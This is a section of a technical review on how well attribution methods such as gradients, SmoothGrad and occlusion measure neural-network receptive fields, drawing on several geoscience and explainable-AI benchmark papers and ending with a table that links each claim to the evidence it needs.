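Synthetic data makes it possible to score maps without removing anything. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, the input is a world map of ocean temperatures with 458 grid cells, and the output is the sum of one piecewise linear function per cell. A network trained on 900,000 samples explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output, so it had nearly learned the true function.

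The gradient and SmoothGrad had an average correlation of almost zero with the true contributions. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1, which sets one cell to zero at a time, both had a correlation of about 0.8. But even a perfect gradient could have zero correlation here, because it measures sensitivity, and a cell's contribution can have the opposite sign to its gradient. It would be fairer to compare SmoothGrad with the true slopes, which are also known, or to compare absolute values.

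*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* reports a more worrying result for receptive fields. When a network compared square and circular frames, the plain gradient was close to zero in the empty parts of the image, because turning on one isolated pixel does not make a frame. Drawing a whole new frame there could still change the answer, so a gradient map would leave out an area that matters. A masking test that filled the area with content from another image would detect this. For one example, SmoothGrad gave mostly negative values, while the plain gradient was positive on the winning frames and negative on the losing one. In a deeper network that counted bands of moist air in climate simulations, both methods produced maps too noisy to interpret.

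Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, scored methods without assuming a correct map. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one to recognise the decade of a global temperature map, then compared each method with a random map. A score of 0 means no better than random and 1 is perfect. Their results for SmoothGrad were mixed:

- In the fully connected network, all methods scored between 0.85 and 0.93 for stability under small changes to the input, and SmoothGrad was not significantly better than the gradient.
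- SmoothGrad did not significantly improve on the gradient at finding pixels whose removal changed the prediction, in either network. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input did better, with scores up to about 0.6.
- SmoothGrad and the other gradient methods did well when the researchers randomised the weights, though noisy maps have an advantage in that test.

The gradient methods scored worse than random on a second removal measure. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to the test, because the effect of masking a pixel also depends on the difference between its original value and the filler. The products $g_i(x'_i - x_i)$ in the masking example account for this difference.

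#### Newer benchmarks

Recent work has mostly questioned the source of the correct answers used in these tests. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from synthetic data may not describe an imperfectly trained network, and recommends building the network by hand. For a receptive field, one could set the weights so that the output is the central pixel plus $\max(0, b - 1)$, where $b$ is a pixel 15 columns away. The field is then exactly those two pixels. When $b < 1$, the plain gradient should miss the distant pixel, while masking it with a value above 1 should detect it.

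*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) changes parts of the input and treats the effect on the model's prediction as the correct answer. This is essentially occlusion, so it is consistent with using masking to check a gradient map and has the same problem with unnatural inputs.

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) compare a network's sensitivities with the true sensitivities of a physical system, which they calculate from its equations. The system is the three-variable Lorenz model of chaotic convection, and the network predicts its state a short time ahead. The network explains 99.99% of the variation in the test data, yet its sensitivities can differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts are best. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a network's gradient map shows physical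 influence. The Lorenz model has no spatial dimension, and they do not describe SmoothGrad.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) is more relevant to networks that output images. It measures how much a segmentation network's confidence in a region falls when the most highly rated pixels are deleted. It also measures "leakage", the share of a map that lies outside the target object. Leakage is unsuitable for receptive fields, because influence from outside the object may be what one wants to detect. The large comparisons still concentrate on classifiers. For example, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 methods on eight networks using 1,000 labelled photographs.

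None of these benchmarks scores the width of a receptive field. The best available check is to compare the gradient radius with a masking radius on the same network, and to try both methods on a small network whose receptive field is known.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each claim. Every measured size also needs the settings used to measure it and an interval based on independent inputs.

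| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond this box can affect the output pixel | The theoretical field, checked by back-propagating through a copy with all weights equal to one |
| The output is sensitive to small changes out to about $r$ pixels | Average absolute or root-mean-square gradients over many real inputs, with a stated cutoff |
| Training changed the size of the field | The same measurement on several untrained copies of the network |
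| Network A has a larger field than network B | The same inputs and measure for both, several trained copies of each, and a curve of influence against distance |
| This network hardly uses anything beyond $r$ pixels | A masking test with at least two fillings, one of them real content, reporting a high percentile as well as the average |
| This patch affected the output in this scene | Occlusion of the patch with several fillings, alone and together with its neighbours |
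| Tiles with this overlap are safe | A direct comparison of the tiled output with the output for the whole image |
| The task needs context out to $r$ pixels | Networks retrained with different field sizes but similar numbers of weights, several copies of each |
| One method measures the field better than another | Closer agreement with a known field in hand-built networks, and with masking in the trained network |
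| The field shows how far physical influence extends | Agreement with a physical calculation or experiment that doesn't use the network |
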